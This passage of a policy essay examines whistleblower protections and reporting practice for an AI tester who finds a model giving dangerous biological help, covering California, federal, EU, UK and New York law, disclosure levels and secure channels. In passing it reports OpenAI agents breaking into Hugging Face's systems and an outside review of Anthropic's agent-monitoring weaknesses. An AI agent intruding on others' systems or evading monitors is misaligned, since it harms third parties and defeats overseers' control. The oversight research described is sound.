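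The transcripts are a separate problem because their danger has little to do with their commercial value. She can tell officials that they exist and where the company keeps them, and let officials decide how to get them. Section 1107.1 protects her for disclosing information but contains no explicit right to copy company files. If she copied the transcripts, her employer might claim that it fired her for taking them and not for reporting what they showed.

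A lawyer could help the employee sort the file. The federal immunity covers showing trade secrets to a lawyer, but only if she suspects a violation, so she should start by describing the problem in general terms.

### The bill in Congress

A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people than California's law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would protect current and former employees of AI companies and their independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger AI may pose to public safety. As introduced, the bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and the worker's own superiors.

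Under this wording, the tester would have little to report if her managers delayed the release and fixed the problem, because the company would have responded appropriately. If they kept the release date and changed nothing, she could report that failure without identifying a law the company had broken. The server engineer and the freelance biologist could do the same.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley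 will lose control of the committee. The bill has sponsors from both parties and could return, but the tester cannot rely on it now.

Congress might also weaken the protection she already has. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a proposed federal package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of one of its authors said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Section 1107.1 is part of California's Labor Code, not its safety rules for developers, so whether the package would override it depends on the final wording.

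### Europe

Now suppose the tester works in the company's Dublin office. Since 2 August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, former employees and job applicants. The server engineer and the freelance biologist would both qualify.

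But like section 1102.5, the Directive protects only reports about breaches of the law. Its broad definition of a breach includes conduct that technically complies with a rule but defeats its purpose, and breaches that are very likely to happen. The tester's finding is not a breach, because discovering that a model is dangerous does not violate the AI Act, but the Act does require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. If her managers planned to release the model unchanged and leave her result out of their report to the AI Office, she could report a likely breach before release. She probably could not if they planned to fix the model and disclose the result.

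An employee could use her company's internal channel, which the Directive requires of companies with at least 50 workers, or go straight to an official one. Official channels include the national authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office, which has its own online reporting tool. Ganz and Koch note that the Directive sets deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. The company could release the model long before the three months were up. The Directive protects employees who go public only in narrow circumstances.

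The Directive's rule on documents suits a hazardous finding better than American law does. A person who reports a breach is not liable for disclosing secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. To show that managers hid a test result, a tester would need the result, its date and perhaps the managers' messages about it, but she would hardly need instructions for repeating the test. The rule therefore gives her a legal reason to leave out detail that officials do not need, although it was not written with biological weapons in mind. It does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the documents, such as hacking into a computer.

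A person's legal position can thus change completely with her job and the place where she works:

| Person who knows of the finding | Labor Code section 1107.1 | Labor Code section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if passed | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed tester on the risk team | May report a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 | May report a suspected breach of law | May report a breach, or a danger the company mishandles | May report a breach of the AI Act |
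| Employed engineer outside the risk team | Not covered | May report a suspected breach of law | Same as the tester | Same as the tester |
| Freelance biologist on contract | Not covered | Not covered | Same as the tester | Same as the tester |

### New York's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to send confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, she could act on them under laws including a state law on data security, the federal law against hacking, and the RAISE Act once it takes effect, as well as under her general authority to enforce the law in civil cases.

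James's appeal invites reports of conduct that is unsafe but legal, which would include a plan to release the tester's model without safeguards. The appeal did not change employment law, so it does not itself protect employees who respond. Ganz and Koch say New York already protects employees who report dangers to public health and safety, and they recommend the law's wording to other legislatures. A tester employed in New York might therefore be protected when using the portal. But the powers on Mondaq's list mostly concern data, hacking and companies' duties to publish and report, so James might have no clear power to act on the warning except by passing it to someone else.

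### Britain's review

Britain's whistleblowing law, the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing, in the public interest, one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to anyone's health or safety. An AI tester could therefore argue that her finding qualifies even if her company has broken no law.

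Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) summarises a government consultation on whether the list's existing categories capture AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The consultation also covers a rule that could deter the tester. A worker who goes to an official recipient such as a regulator must show that her information is "substantially true", but she need not show this when she tells her employer. The tester could meet the higher standard more easily by reporting only what she observed. She can be confident that the model gave certain answers in her tests, but much less confident that those answers would let an amateur build a weapon.

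The consultation also considers protecting some self-employed people, which could help freelance testers. The government's first impression is that volunteers have a weaker case.

On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee why they had left over safety concerns. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that the committee put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet. Testimony from people who chose to leave cannot show how common such pressure is, but restrictive contracts and money at stake also feature in the American cases.

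In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, the last of which was insufficient protection for whistleblowers. It wants ministers to create protected channels for them. How useful such a channel would be to the tester would depend on which body received her report. The AI Security Institute could judge her evidence but has no power to stop a release. The committee proposes a new regulator with that power, which would need the institute's help to understand what she had found.

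### How broad the protection should be

Most of these laws were written for industries in which dangerous conduct is usually illegal. In AI, such conduct may well be legal, as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in their "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. LawAI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative both want the law to protect warnings about serious dangers even if the company has broken no rule.

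LawAI also considers California's list of dangers too narrow. It imagines a model that gives extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Hundreds of people might die, but section 1107.1 would probably not protect an employee who reported the model, because the weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk do not include ordinary bombs. Illinois avoids this problem by protecting any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law imperfect but the "high-water mark" among the states, although the Illinois and New York laws cover a wider range of dangers.

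The argument against a broad standard, which LawAI takes seriously, is that it could protect leaks. If the law protected every disclosure related to a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's employee and obtain the competitor's model weights or research secrets under cover of a safety complaint. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could also help malicious people or foreign governments reproduce them. A published transcript from the tester's file, for example, would help them do so.

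LawAI suggests a compromise in which the law would cover a wide range of dangers but protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. This answers most of the objection, because the harm from a leak depends on who receives the information, not on how the law defines danger. For example, a report about explosives sent only to a secure office would not give the information to competitors or terrorists.

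Ganz and Koch would protect disclosures to more recipients, including law enforcement, regulators and members of Congress, but they do not recommend that American law protect disclosures to the public. With more recipients, an employee can try another office if the first ignores her. However, a hazardous transcript might also reach more inboxes, and a congressional office is unlikely to have a safe place to keep one.

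A broad standard also puts employees at risk, because phrases like "substantial and specific danger" are open to argument. An employee may learn whether her report qualified only after she has lost her job and gone to court. California's list is narrow, but a tester whose finding clearly fits it knows that her report qualifies. A law could name the dangers that always qualify and add a general clause for the rest. To reduce the remaining risk, Ganz and Koch propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of her report.

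They also want the law to protect warnings that people give as part of their ordinary work. Finding dangerous capabilities is the tester's job, so in some states her employer could argue that she was only doing her job and was not a whistleblower. California largely avoids this argument because it defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk.

Ganz and Koch also ask lawmakers to ensure that the offices receiving these reports have technical experts or quick access to them. The recipients that are legally safest for the tester may not be able to evaluate her finding. For example, a lawyer in the Attorney General's office would need a biologist to tell him whether she is right that a model is dangerous.

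## How much detail a report should contain

The lawyer in the Attorney General's office needs enough detail from the tester's report to decide whom to call and how quickly, while the biologist who advises him needs enough to decide whether the finding is true. If the tester writes a single document for both, she will probably include more detail than the lawyer needs or leave out some that the biologist needs.

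### California's four questions

An official report can be very short. SB 53's text, as Counsel Stack publishes it, requires California's form for critical safety incidents to include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it had to do with internal use of a frontier model

These are a minimum, so the Office of Emergency Services may ask for more.

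Four answers can be enough after a real incident. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and somebody dies as a result. An official could tell from the form that the law applies, how long ago the theft happened and which agency to alert. He could then check the story with the police or a hospital, because a death leaves records outside the company. The tester's result has left no such records, so officials can judge it only by her report.

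She would also struggle to complete the form. Her finding is not an incident under SB 53, so she could not answer the second item honestly. The state's portal has no category for a test result either. It takes reports of critical safety incidents and developers' periodic summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

If the office read her report anyway, her plain statement might say that a model due for release in six weeks gives expert-level help with one step in making a biological agent. That would be enough for an official to call the company and look for a biologist, but to press for a delay he would also need to know how often the model succeeded, whether its safety filters were on, and whether a patient reader could find the same help in a library. The last point also matters legally because California's definition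 of catastrophic risk leaves out publicly available information.

A short form keeps most hazardous detail out, but the four items don't include an instruction to omit it. A nervous reporter could paste a whole transcript into the space for the plain statement. The office could reduce that risk with one line asking people not to include prompts, model outputs or the names of biological agents.

### Sorting information by recipient

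Differential disclosure, the proposal by Kolt and colleagues to give each recipient only the parts it needs, starts by sorting a developer's information into three categories:

- *Development and deployment* covers how the company built the model, what it is training next and where people use its models. Only government receives this.
- *Risks and harms* covers the results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Government, other participating developers and independent experts all receive this.
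- *Mitigations* covers the model's safeguards and the company's internal controls. It goes to the same three groups.

An appendix applies these categories to biology. Only government would get a list of the biology papers, laboratory protocols and datasets in the training data, and a description of any methods the company used to strengthen the model's biological skills. Government and the other two groups would all get the methods and results of tests for biological risk, including evidence of whether the model can help someone acquire or make a dangerous agent.

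This protects trade secrets much better than it protects the public, because a rival company would receive evidence of what the tester's model can do. Kolt and colleagues also list the documents in each category, and their list for risks and harms includes the "underlying code and data" of safety tests. Read literally, that would send the tester's transcripts to every participating company.

Other developers have good reason to hear about her finding, because their own models may have the same capability. Kolt and colleagues expect outside experts to have very good information security, and they would let a developer send dangerous details to some government bodies and not others. For fellow developers, though, the main condition is that only companies that contribute reports may receive them. This encourages companies to take part, but it doesn't show that they can keep sensitive information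 secret.

The boundary between the categories is also unclear. The biology appendix puts tests of general scientific skill, including practical know-how, in the government-only category and evidence of dangerous biological capabilities in the shared category. The tester's finding fits both descriptions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and do not offer a precise rule for separating them.

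A developer could fix much of this by sorting the information twice, first for trade secrets and then for hazardous detail. A rival that received what was left would learn that it should test its own models for help with a certain kind of laboratory work, and perhaps which safeguard had reduced the problem. It could write its own prompts for those tests, so it would not need the developer's.

O'Brien and colleagues also say that a capability report should include the names of the developer and the model, a full account of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It should also carry a sensitivity label, so that whoever opens it knows how to handle it before reading further. Some entries, such as the identities of the people who ran the tests, could stay with the coordinator that sorts the reports.

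The two proposals differ on trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues would give government the model's architecture, training data and training methods, while O'Brien and colleagues would leave these out because thieves who want to build a competing system might try to steal them. The shorter list seems better for a first warning, since an official does not need to know a model's architecture to decide whether its release should wait. The agency could ask for the training data later if it mattered, for example to learn whether removing certain papers would have prevented the problem.

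Neither list specifies how to handle the prompts and outputs. A "full account" of the tests might mean one page of scores or a thousand transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues say the level of detail still has to be worked out.

### One finding at four levels

The tester could describe her result at any of four levels of detail, each including the levels before it. The fourth adds her questions, any technique that got the model past a refusal, and the model's answers.

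| Level | What the report contains | What the reader can decide | What a thief would gain | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold crossed | The model has crossed the company's threshold for biological risk | Whether to ask for more, and whom to ask | The name of a model worth waiting for or stealing | Staff who receive and route reports |
| 2. Score and broad domain | The model scored, say, 78% on a test of practical laboratory skills | Which specialists should look at the report, and how soon | The general area in which the model is useful | Senior officials at the responsible agency |
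| 3. Test design and comparison with human experts | How many questions she asked, who marked the answers, which safeguards were on, and how experts compare | Whether the finding is credible enough to seek a delay or order more tests | A better idea of how far to trust the model's help, and some of the company's testing methods | Government specialists in biology and AI testing, and a few vetted advisers |
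| 4. Prompts and outputs | The exact step, the questions and the answers | Whether the answers are correct, and whether another team can repeat the result | Usable help, and a way to get more of it | The developer, and the few government biologists who must check the answers |

A report is much more useful at the third level than at the second. A score of 78% means little by itself, because the questions may be easy or human specialists may score 95%. The danger rises most between the third and fourth levels, because at the fourth a reader can get hazardous information from the report without access to the model. A first report should therefore normally stop at the third level, and its first page should stay at the first or second for people who only have to pass the report on.

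The length of a detail is a poor guide to its level. Ten pages on how the graders marked the answers would be fairly harmless, but the name of the step, which is only a few words, belongs at the fourth level.

Even harmless test questions may need protection. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises testers to withhold sensitive details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of a test. If a developer trains a later model on leaked questions, that model may score well only because it has seen the answers.

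Reporting to government at the third level would not be a radical change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of three companies' published reports, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company may share information with authorities, including the design of its tests, the results and any robustness checks. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework half marks for sharing results with those who need them, noting that the company decides what to include.

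### What makes a summary credible

A third-level report asks its reader to trust a test whose questions he can't see. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* helps with this, because most of its 28 criteria concern how a company ran a test and not what the model answered. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and removed or changed items that reviewers thought too sensitive to publish. The criteria fall into six groups:

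- *Relevance to a threat.* The report says what sort of person might misuse the capability, and what score would have been reassuring or worrying.
- *Test and marking.* It gives the number and type of questions, the graders' qualifications, whether they knew who had written the answers, and how often they agreed.
- *Getting the model to do its best.* It identifies the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the effort testers made to bring out its full ability.
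- *Results.* It gives the average or best score, the uncertainty and the number of runs.
- *Comparison.* It describes the people who took the same test, their scores, and the time and resources they had, or explains why nobody took it.
- *Interpretation.* It states the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreement.

Some of these details can change an official's decision. If the tester switched off the safety filters, her result shows what the model can do without them but not what an ordinary user could get from it. If the company replies that its filters solve the problem, the official would need to know whether anyone had tried to get round them. *STREAM* allows a company to leave the methods for defeating safeguards out of its public report if it gives them to at least one outside body, such as a government institute.

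A report should also show officials both a model's average score and its best score. In one of *STREAM*'s invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% on its best run. An honest student might care most about the average, but a poisoner can ask the same question many times. He would still have to recognise the good answer, which is difficult for an amateur, so the best score alone could overstate the danger.

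The tester's evidence does not fully meet these criteria. Only one colleague marked the answers, and no specialist took the same test, so she has no human score to compare with the model's. She may not have decided in advance what result would count as dangerous. *STREAM* accepts a test without human participants if the report explains why and offers another point of comparison, such as an expert panel's judgment of what score would be worrying. She should state these gaps herself. A government biologist would find them anyway, and knowing about them early would help the agency decide what to test again.

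An evaluator can write a useful one-page summary without naming the hazardous agent or the step involved. It would include the scores, the number of runs, how the answers were marked and which filters were on, and would describe the skill in general terms, such as "solving practical problems in a laboratory".

*STREAM* also calls for a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out. An employee sending a first warning would be safer using a harmless question of similar difficulty instead, since she may misjudge which words reveal a dangerous step.

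The standard covers tests that use a fixed set of questions. Its developers warn that freer exploration of a model, or trials in which people use a model to complete a task, need further reporting. The standard measures only how well a company describes a test, so a company could earn full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed one.

Where a company must withhold hazardous details, *STREAM* recommends that it give them to an independent body, which adds its own statement to the public report. The reader then has to trust that body instead of the company alone. The tester cannot easily arrange such a statement, because the details belong to her employer. Her colleague could confirm what he marked, but then the company would have two people to identify instead of one.

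### The argument for sending everything

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that reports to regulators should be "as complete as reasonably possible". It calls for a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring criteria and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, so that auditors could check the work and other developers could repeat it.

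Delaney and colleagues' guide is for companies that report regularly on the risks of using their own models internally. California and New York leave most of the content of those reports to the developer, so a company can omit findings that embarrass it. Delaney and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing unless the company explains it. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which left out some sabotage tests of GPT-5 and said that the model's limited abilities made them unnecessary.

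This is a good argument against letting companies send only a favourable summary, but a weaker one for attaching transcripts to every report. The guide itself separates information by how dangerous it is, and puts evidence about what a malicious employee could do with a model, including tests of biological capabilities, in a confidential annex. Under the guide, a report's depth should also depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one.

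There is still disagreement over whether the company should send the prompts with the report or keep them until a specialist asks for them. Sending them gives the regulator evidence that the company cannot later alter or delete, but it also creates another copy that someone could steal. For a finding as hazardous as the tester's, the company could keep the full record and list in its report each kind of material it has withheld, why it did so, and how the agency can see it. A hash commitment, a short code computed from the record, would let the agency check later that nobody had changed it.

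Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to present the best arguments against their own conclusion that a model is safe. The tester could likewise give the best reasons to think her finding is less serious than it looks, such as the difficulty of the remaining steps. This would take only a few sentences and require no operational detail.

### Proving the finding without sending the record

A government biologist may still want to see the evidence before an agency asks a company to delay a product. A supervised demonstration, access to the model, or an inspection at the company would let her see it without anyone sending her the file.

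A demonstration is the quickest option. The company invites the biologist to a secure room and runs the test while she watches. She forms an opinion but takes no copies away. This might take several people a day, but a demonstration is easy to manipulate. The company could run a different version of the model, leave on a filter that users know how to avoid, or pick the questions on which the model does badly. She should therefore choose some of the tester's questions at random, run them several times and add a few of her own. Even then, one session gives little evidence of how often the model succeeds, and she will remember what she has read.

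With access to the model, the agency can repeat the whole test itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, outsiders can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets outsiders retrain the model. Black-box access would probably be enough to check the tester's finding if the agency could use a version without safety filters, because those filters can hide what a model can do.

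Repeating the test can reveal that the tester exaggerated the danger or missed some of it, but it takes time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators get anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. The tester has six weeks, or 30 working days, so a long evaluation would use most of them. The company must also assign staff to help, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse an unfiltered model or leak its output. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator does.

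Access has two further drawbacks in a case like this one. The agency needs biologists who can write and mark such a test, and a small office may have none. Repeating the test successfully also produces a second set of hazardous transcripts. The agency should leave these on the company's system and take away only the marks, because copying them to its own computers would undo much of the benefit of not asking for the first set.

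Outsiders can learn the most through inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as its own employees. An inspector could read the tester's original transcripts, check when she ran the test and find out what her managers did next, without any of the record having to leave the building.

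Outside investigations like these have only just begun. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Both investigations examined a company's control over its own agents, not whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Both companies had also agreed to be investigated, and the tester's employer might not agree.

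Inspectors are likely to come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, so companies will want to supervise them, limit what they take away, and stop them from joining a competitor soon afterwards. Negotiating these terms could use up the six weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on the terms in advance and keeping evaluators in place continuously. A team already in place could examine the tester's finding within days, if its terms covered biological tests.

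### What an employee can offer instead

Only the company can invite an official to a demonstration, open an account for an agency or let an inspector in. If the tester shared her own login, she would give her employer a strong reason to dismiss her and might break the law.

She can still tell officials what to ask for. Besides saying where the transcripts are, she could identify the version of the model and the general type of test. Officials would have to use this carefully, because if an agency demanded the transcripts of one test from one day, the company could work out at once who had reported it. A request for all biological test results from the past three months would protect her better, though the agency would have more material to read and store.

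An institute that already tests the company's models before release could check her result without mentioning her, by adding questions about the same kind of laboratory work to its usual tests. This would work only if the office that received her report could share it with the institute and the company had already given the institute access to this model.

If the company refuses every request, officials may have only the summary in the report. That summary would have to be detailed enough to justify using whatever legal powers they have to demand the rest, though it would not prove that the model is dangerous.

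## How reports are received and kept secure

Even a careful summary does little good if it goes to the wrong place, as when OpenAI emailed its notice about the Medicare intrusion to a low-level public inbox. The EU and California have each opened an online channel specifically for reports about AI. Encryption can protect a report in transit, but the official who opens it could still forward it, print it or leave it on a laptop. A safe channel therefore also needs rules about who may read a report and where they may keep it.

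### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), it was the first official channel in the world for people who work in AI. AIWI is not neutral, because it gave limited advice on the tool's policies. It also says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

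The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or certain other AI systems the office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's list, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Users can live outside the EU, so the tester could use the tool from California, although the EU's protection from retaliation would not cover her there. She could report her finding even if her company has broken no law, because the Commission also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health.

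She could write her report in any official EU language, attach supporting documents, and leave out her name. The tool then gives her a secure inbox where, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, she can follow the case and answer officials' questions while staying anonymous.

The office has also set itself deadlines, listed in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it describes what it has done. The release is 30 working days away, and the tester might wait almost half that time just to learn that the office can handle her case, so she should put the release date in the first sentence of her report.

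Pingen reports that the office has promised certified encryption and restricted internal access. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need a whistleblower's consent before giving a third party anything that identifies her. This rule may not protect her evidence, however. If she attached a transcript with no names in it, the rule would not obviously stop the three officials from sending it to a colleague.

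An outside researcher who found the same capability through a user account would struggle to find a suitable European channel. The whistleblower tool is meant for people with a professional connection to the company, which he lacks. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two other channels. The general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. The other channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. They submit a signed form by email, which would be a poor way to send hazardous evidence.

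### California's portal

California's portal serves companies more than their employees. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal and says developers and members of the public can use it confidentially. Unlike the European Commission's page, the Cal OES page does not mention an anonymous inbox. It also does not say how soon anyone will reply or how many officials can open a report.

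The tester has a better route in California, where SB 53 lets covered employees report through the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs under an older law. A phone call has one advantage over a web form, which is that nobody can attach a transcript. But the official would have only his notes, so the tester would probably have to follow up with a short written summary.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that SB 53 does not meet the standard the EU has set. Blueprint, which campaigns for whistleblowers, wants official channels to be comprehensive, accessible, anonymous, and staffed by people who understand the technical issues. These are sensible criteria for protecting the reporter, but a channel that meets them all could still mishandle a dangerous document.

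### Material too dangerous for a web form

Neither the European Commission's page nor Cal OES's states a procedure for material too hazardous to send through an ordinary web form. The Commission's page invites supporting documents without excluding any kind. An employee who wants officials to believe her would naturally upload her strongest evidence, which may be the full set of transcripts. Copies could exist on her computer, on the tool's server and in its backups before an official realised what the transcripts contained.

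An agency could prevent much of this by using a few lines above the upload button to ask reporters whether they have anything that could help a reader repeat the finding, and to tell them to describe it in general terms instead of attaching it. An official could then use the inbox to arrange for a specialist to see the evidence in a secure room or at the company.

A company that sends hazardous material directly needs a secure route too. Kolt and colleagues say developers should send safety information with the same high level of security that experts advise them to use internally. A company that keeps its model's weights on isolated machines should not email a description of what the model can do to a shared government address. Agreeing on the route before there is anything to report would save time later, because the two sides would already have checked each other's systems and exchanged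 encryption keys.

### Anonymity and proof

A more specific report is more convincing, but fewer people could have written it. Suppose the tester's company has 2,000 employees. If she writes only that one of its models is dangerous, any of them could have written the report, or it could be a hoax. If she adds that the danger appeared in a biology test, the writer is probably one of the 40 people who work on biological risk. If she quotes the result, and only five people saw it, her employer could question all five in an afternoon.

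The risk arises when the employer sees the detail, so officials can reduce it by being careful about what they repeat. If the tester tells them that the model scored 78%, they might tell the company only that they have concerns about its biological tests. She can also release information gradually, saying at first that the score was "above 70%" and giving the exact figure later if an official explains why he needs it. A two-way inbox makes this possible, whereas a reporter with only one chance to write has to guess how much detail will persuade someone.

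A whistleblower has to prove that she works at the company and that her finding is true. Researchers have made some progress on the first. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes prototypes that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. One generates a random grocery list, which the whistleblower emails from her work account to her personal one. Anyone at work who read the email would see only the list. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature that identifies the company. She uploads the email, and the tool checks the signature and the list. It then gives her a credential she can show others to prove she has an email address at the company, without giving her name.

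Another prototype recognises a company's office network while disguising the visit as traffic to an ordinary website. It works best for large organisations, whose network addresses are publicly known. People who are not employees may also use the same network, and the approach fits poorly with Psst's advice to avoid work networks altogether.

With such a credential, an official could rule out most pranksters and competitors without learning the tester's name. He still could not tell whether the model gave the answers she described, because someone with a company email address could lie or honestly misread a test. He would need access to the model or its records to check the finding.

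### Help before filing

The tester may want advice before she decides to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service lets people ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She would submit a question through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and receive a code for logging in again. AIWI's staff would help her refine the question and choose experts, whom they would then contact. Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes their answers to her and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

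AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose company does not publish its test results. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him ask instead which considerations should decide the matter and what other leading labs have done. The revised question is more useful to him and reveals less about his employer. AIWI also suggests that people consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read their question could tell who wrote it.

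The tester could ask what comparison with human specialists a company needs before concluding that a model meaningfully helps with practical laboratory work. Staff at several companies might ask the same question. The answer would help her judge the biggest gap in her evidence, which is that no specialist has taken her test. However, Tom's answers take about three weeks, half the time she has, and AIWI cannot guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

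AIWI lets experts use what they learn from a question in their own research, because it could not realistically forbid this. That is harmless if the question is about testing standards. But if she named the step in weapon-making, she would be giving strangers an idea hazard, which they would remember even if they kept their promise of confidentiality.

Lawyers can help with the decisions that follow. Psst says its lawyers first check a person's account and gather the relevant documents, then work out a strategy with her. They may file a submission with a regulator, approach Congress, or introduce her to a journalist. The first consultation is free, and Psst aims to arrange it within five days. Conversations are legally privileged, so the lawyers must keep them confidential. A whistleblower's lawyer may not know which words in a biological report are dangerous, but AIWI's *Contact Hub* says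 support organisations can ask for its technical experts.

Psst also runs the Safe, an online service where people who are not ready to act can store an account of their concerns. The depositor's device encrypts her account before sending it, and only Psst's legal team holds the key. She can ask for a lawyer immediately or leave the account sealed until somebody else deposits a similar concern. If a match appears and she has asked to hear about it, the lawyers open her account and contact her. They speak to each depositor separately and do not tell either who the other is.

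In this arrangement, a depositor has to trust Psst's lawyers not to open her account early. Trapp describes a prototype that would make this much harder for anyone to do. It splits each encrypted account into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organisations. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived, and the recipient can then reassemble and decrypt the account.

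A sealed account makes sense for wrongdoing that several people notice over months, such as fraud, because nobody has to be the first to come forward. It suits the tester badly because perhaps four other people know about her result, they might never use the Safe, and the model could be on sale before a match appears. She would do better to ask for a lawyer at once.

She should also keep the transcripts out of the Safe, since depositing them would create a copy outside both the company and the government. Even the label on a deposit could be sensitive, because Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that it can find matches. A thief who saw her employer's name next to "biological testing" would know where to look for her findings, though the label would not reveal them.

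### Who may read a report in California

Once a report reaches an agency, its safety depends partly on how many officials can open it. The California Legislature requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to some reports to staff with "a specific need to know". A biologist checking the claim would have such a need. But the rule covers only reports related to a company's internal use of its models, so it does not expressly cover a report about a model that the public uses, or an employee's report to the Attorney General. Officials could sensibly apply the same rule to those reports.

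Colleagues are not the only potential readers. California's Public Records Act generally lets people request documents that the state holds. SB 53 contains a public-records exemption, a rule that keeps certain documents from being released on request, for three kinds of report:

- reports of critical safety incidents
- companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- reports from covered employees

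The state constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits public access in this way. They said that releasing some of what these reports contain could endanger people or hamper officials' response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the tester's description of the model's skill, but a weaker one to withhold the date her managers learned of it. The exemption still covers the whole report. This makes it simple to apply and spares officials from deciding line by line what is safe to release, which they might get wrong. It also prevents journalists from using a records request to find out whether the state ignored a warning.

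The exemption also depends on who sends the finding. If the tester reports it to the Attorney General as a covered employee, her report is exempt. But SB 53 may not protect a letter in which her managers voluntarily send the same facts to the Office of Emergency Services, because the letter is neither an incident report nor an assessment of internal use. It may not protect a letter from a freelance biologist either. Another exemption in the state's records law might apply, but a company's lawyers would want to confirm that before sending anything.

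Officials may also pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to public safety, national security, trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. But SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't require officials to remove hazardous passages before sharing a report.

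### How the risk grows with each reader

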